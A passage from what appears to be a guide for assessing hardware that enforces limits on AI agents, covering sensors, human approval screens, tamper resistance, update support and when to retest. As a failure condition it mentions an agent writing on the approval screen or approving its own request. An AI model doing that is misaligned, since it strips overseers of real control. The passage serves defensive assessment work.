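| Does the sensor detect people? | Miss rates for adults and children in realistic conditions | Enough trials to support the required rate | A miss rate that is too high or that nobody has measured |
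| Can people approve safely? | The approval screen, and a list of everyone who can change the limit or sign updates | A study of whether ordinary users notice a wrong amount | The agent can write on the screen or approve its own request |
| What can someone with the device do? | Certificates that cover the program enforcing the limit | A physical security test at the level the threat model requires | The limit fails at that level, or one device's key works for others |
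| Will fixes arrive? | The support end date, and past times from report to installed fix | A check that the device refuses outdated software | The device accepts a version with a known flaw, or support ends while the limit still needs it |

If the maker won't provide an item, the assessor should record that part of the limit as unproven, even if the device passes every other test.

The assessment also needs an expiry date. The assessor should repeat the software tests when the device gets a more capable model, when an update changes the check, or when someone publishes a relevant attack. Given the gap AISI measured for open-weight models, a security test more than six months old may not cover what an agent on the device can now do. A fixed speed cap with no data connection needs less frequent testing, mainly to confirm that its sensor and relay still work.
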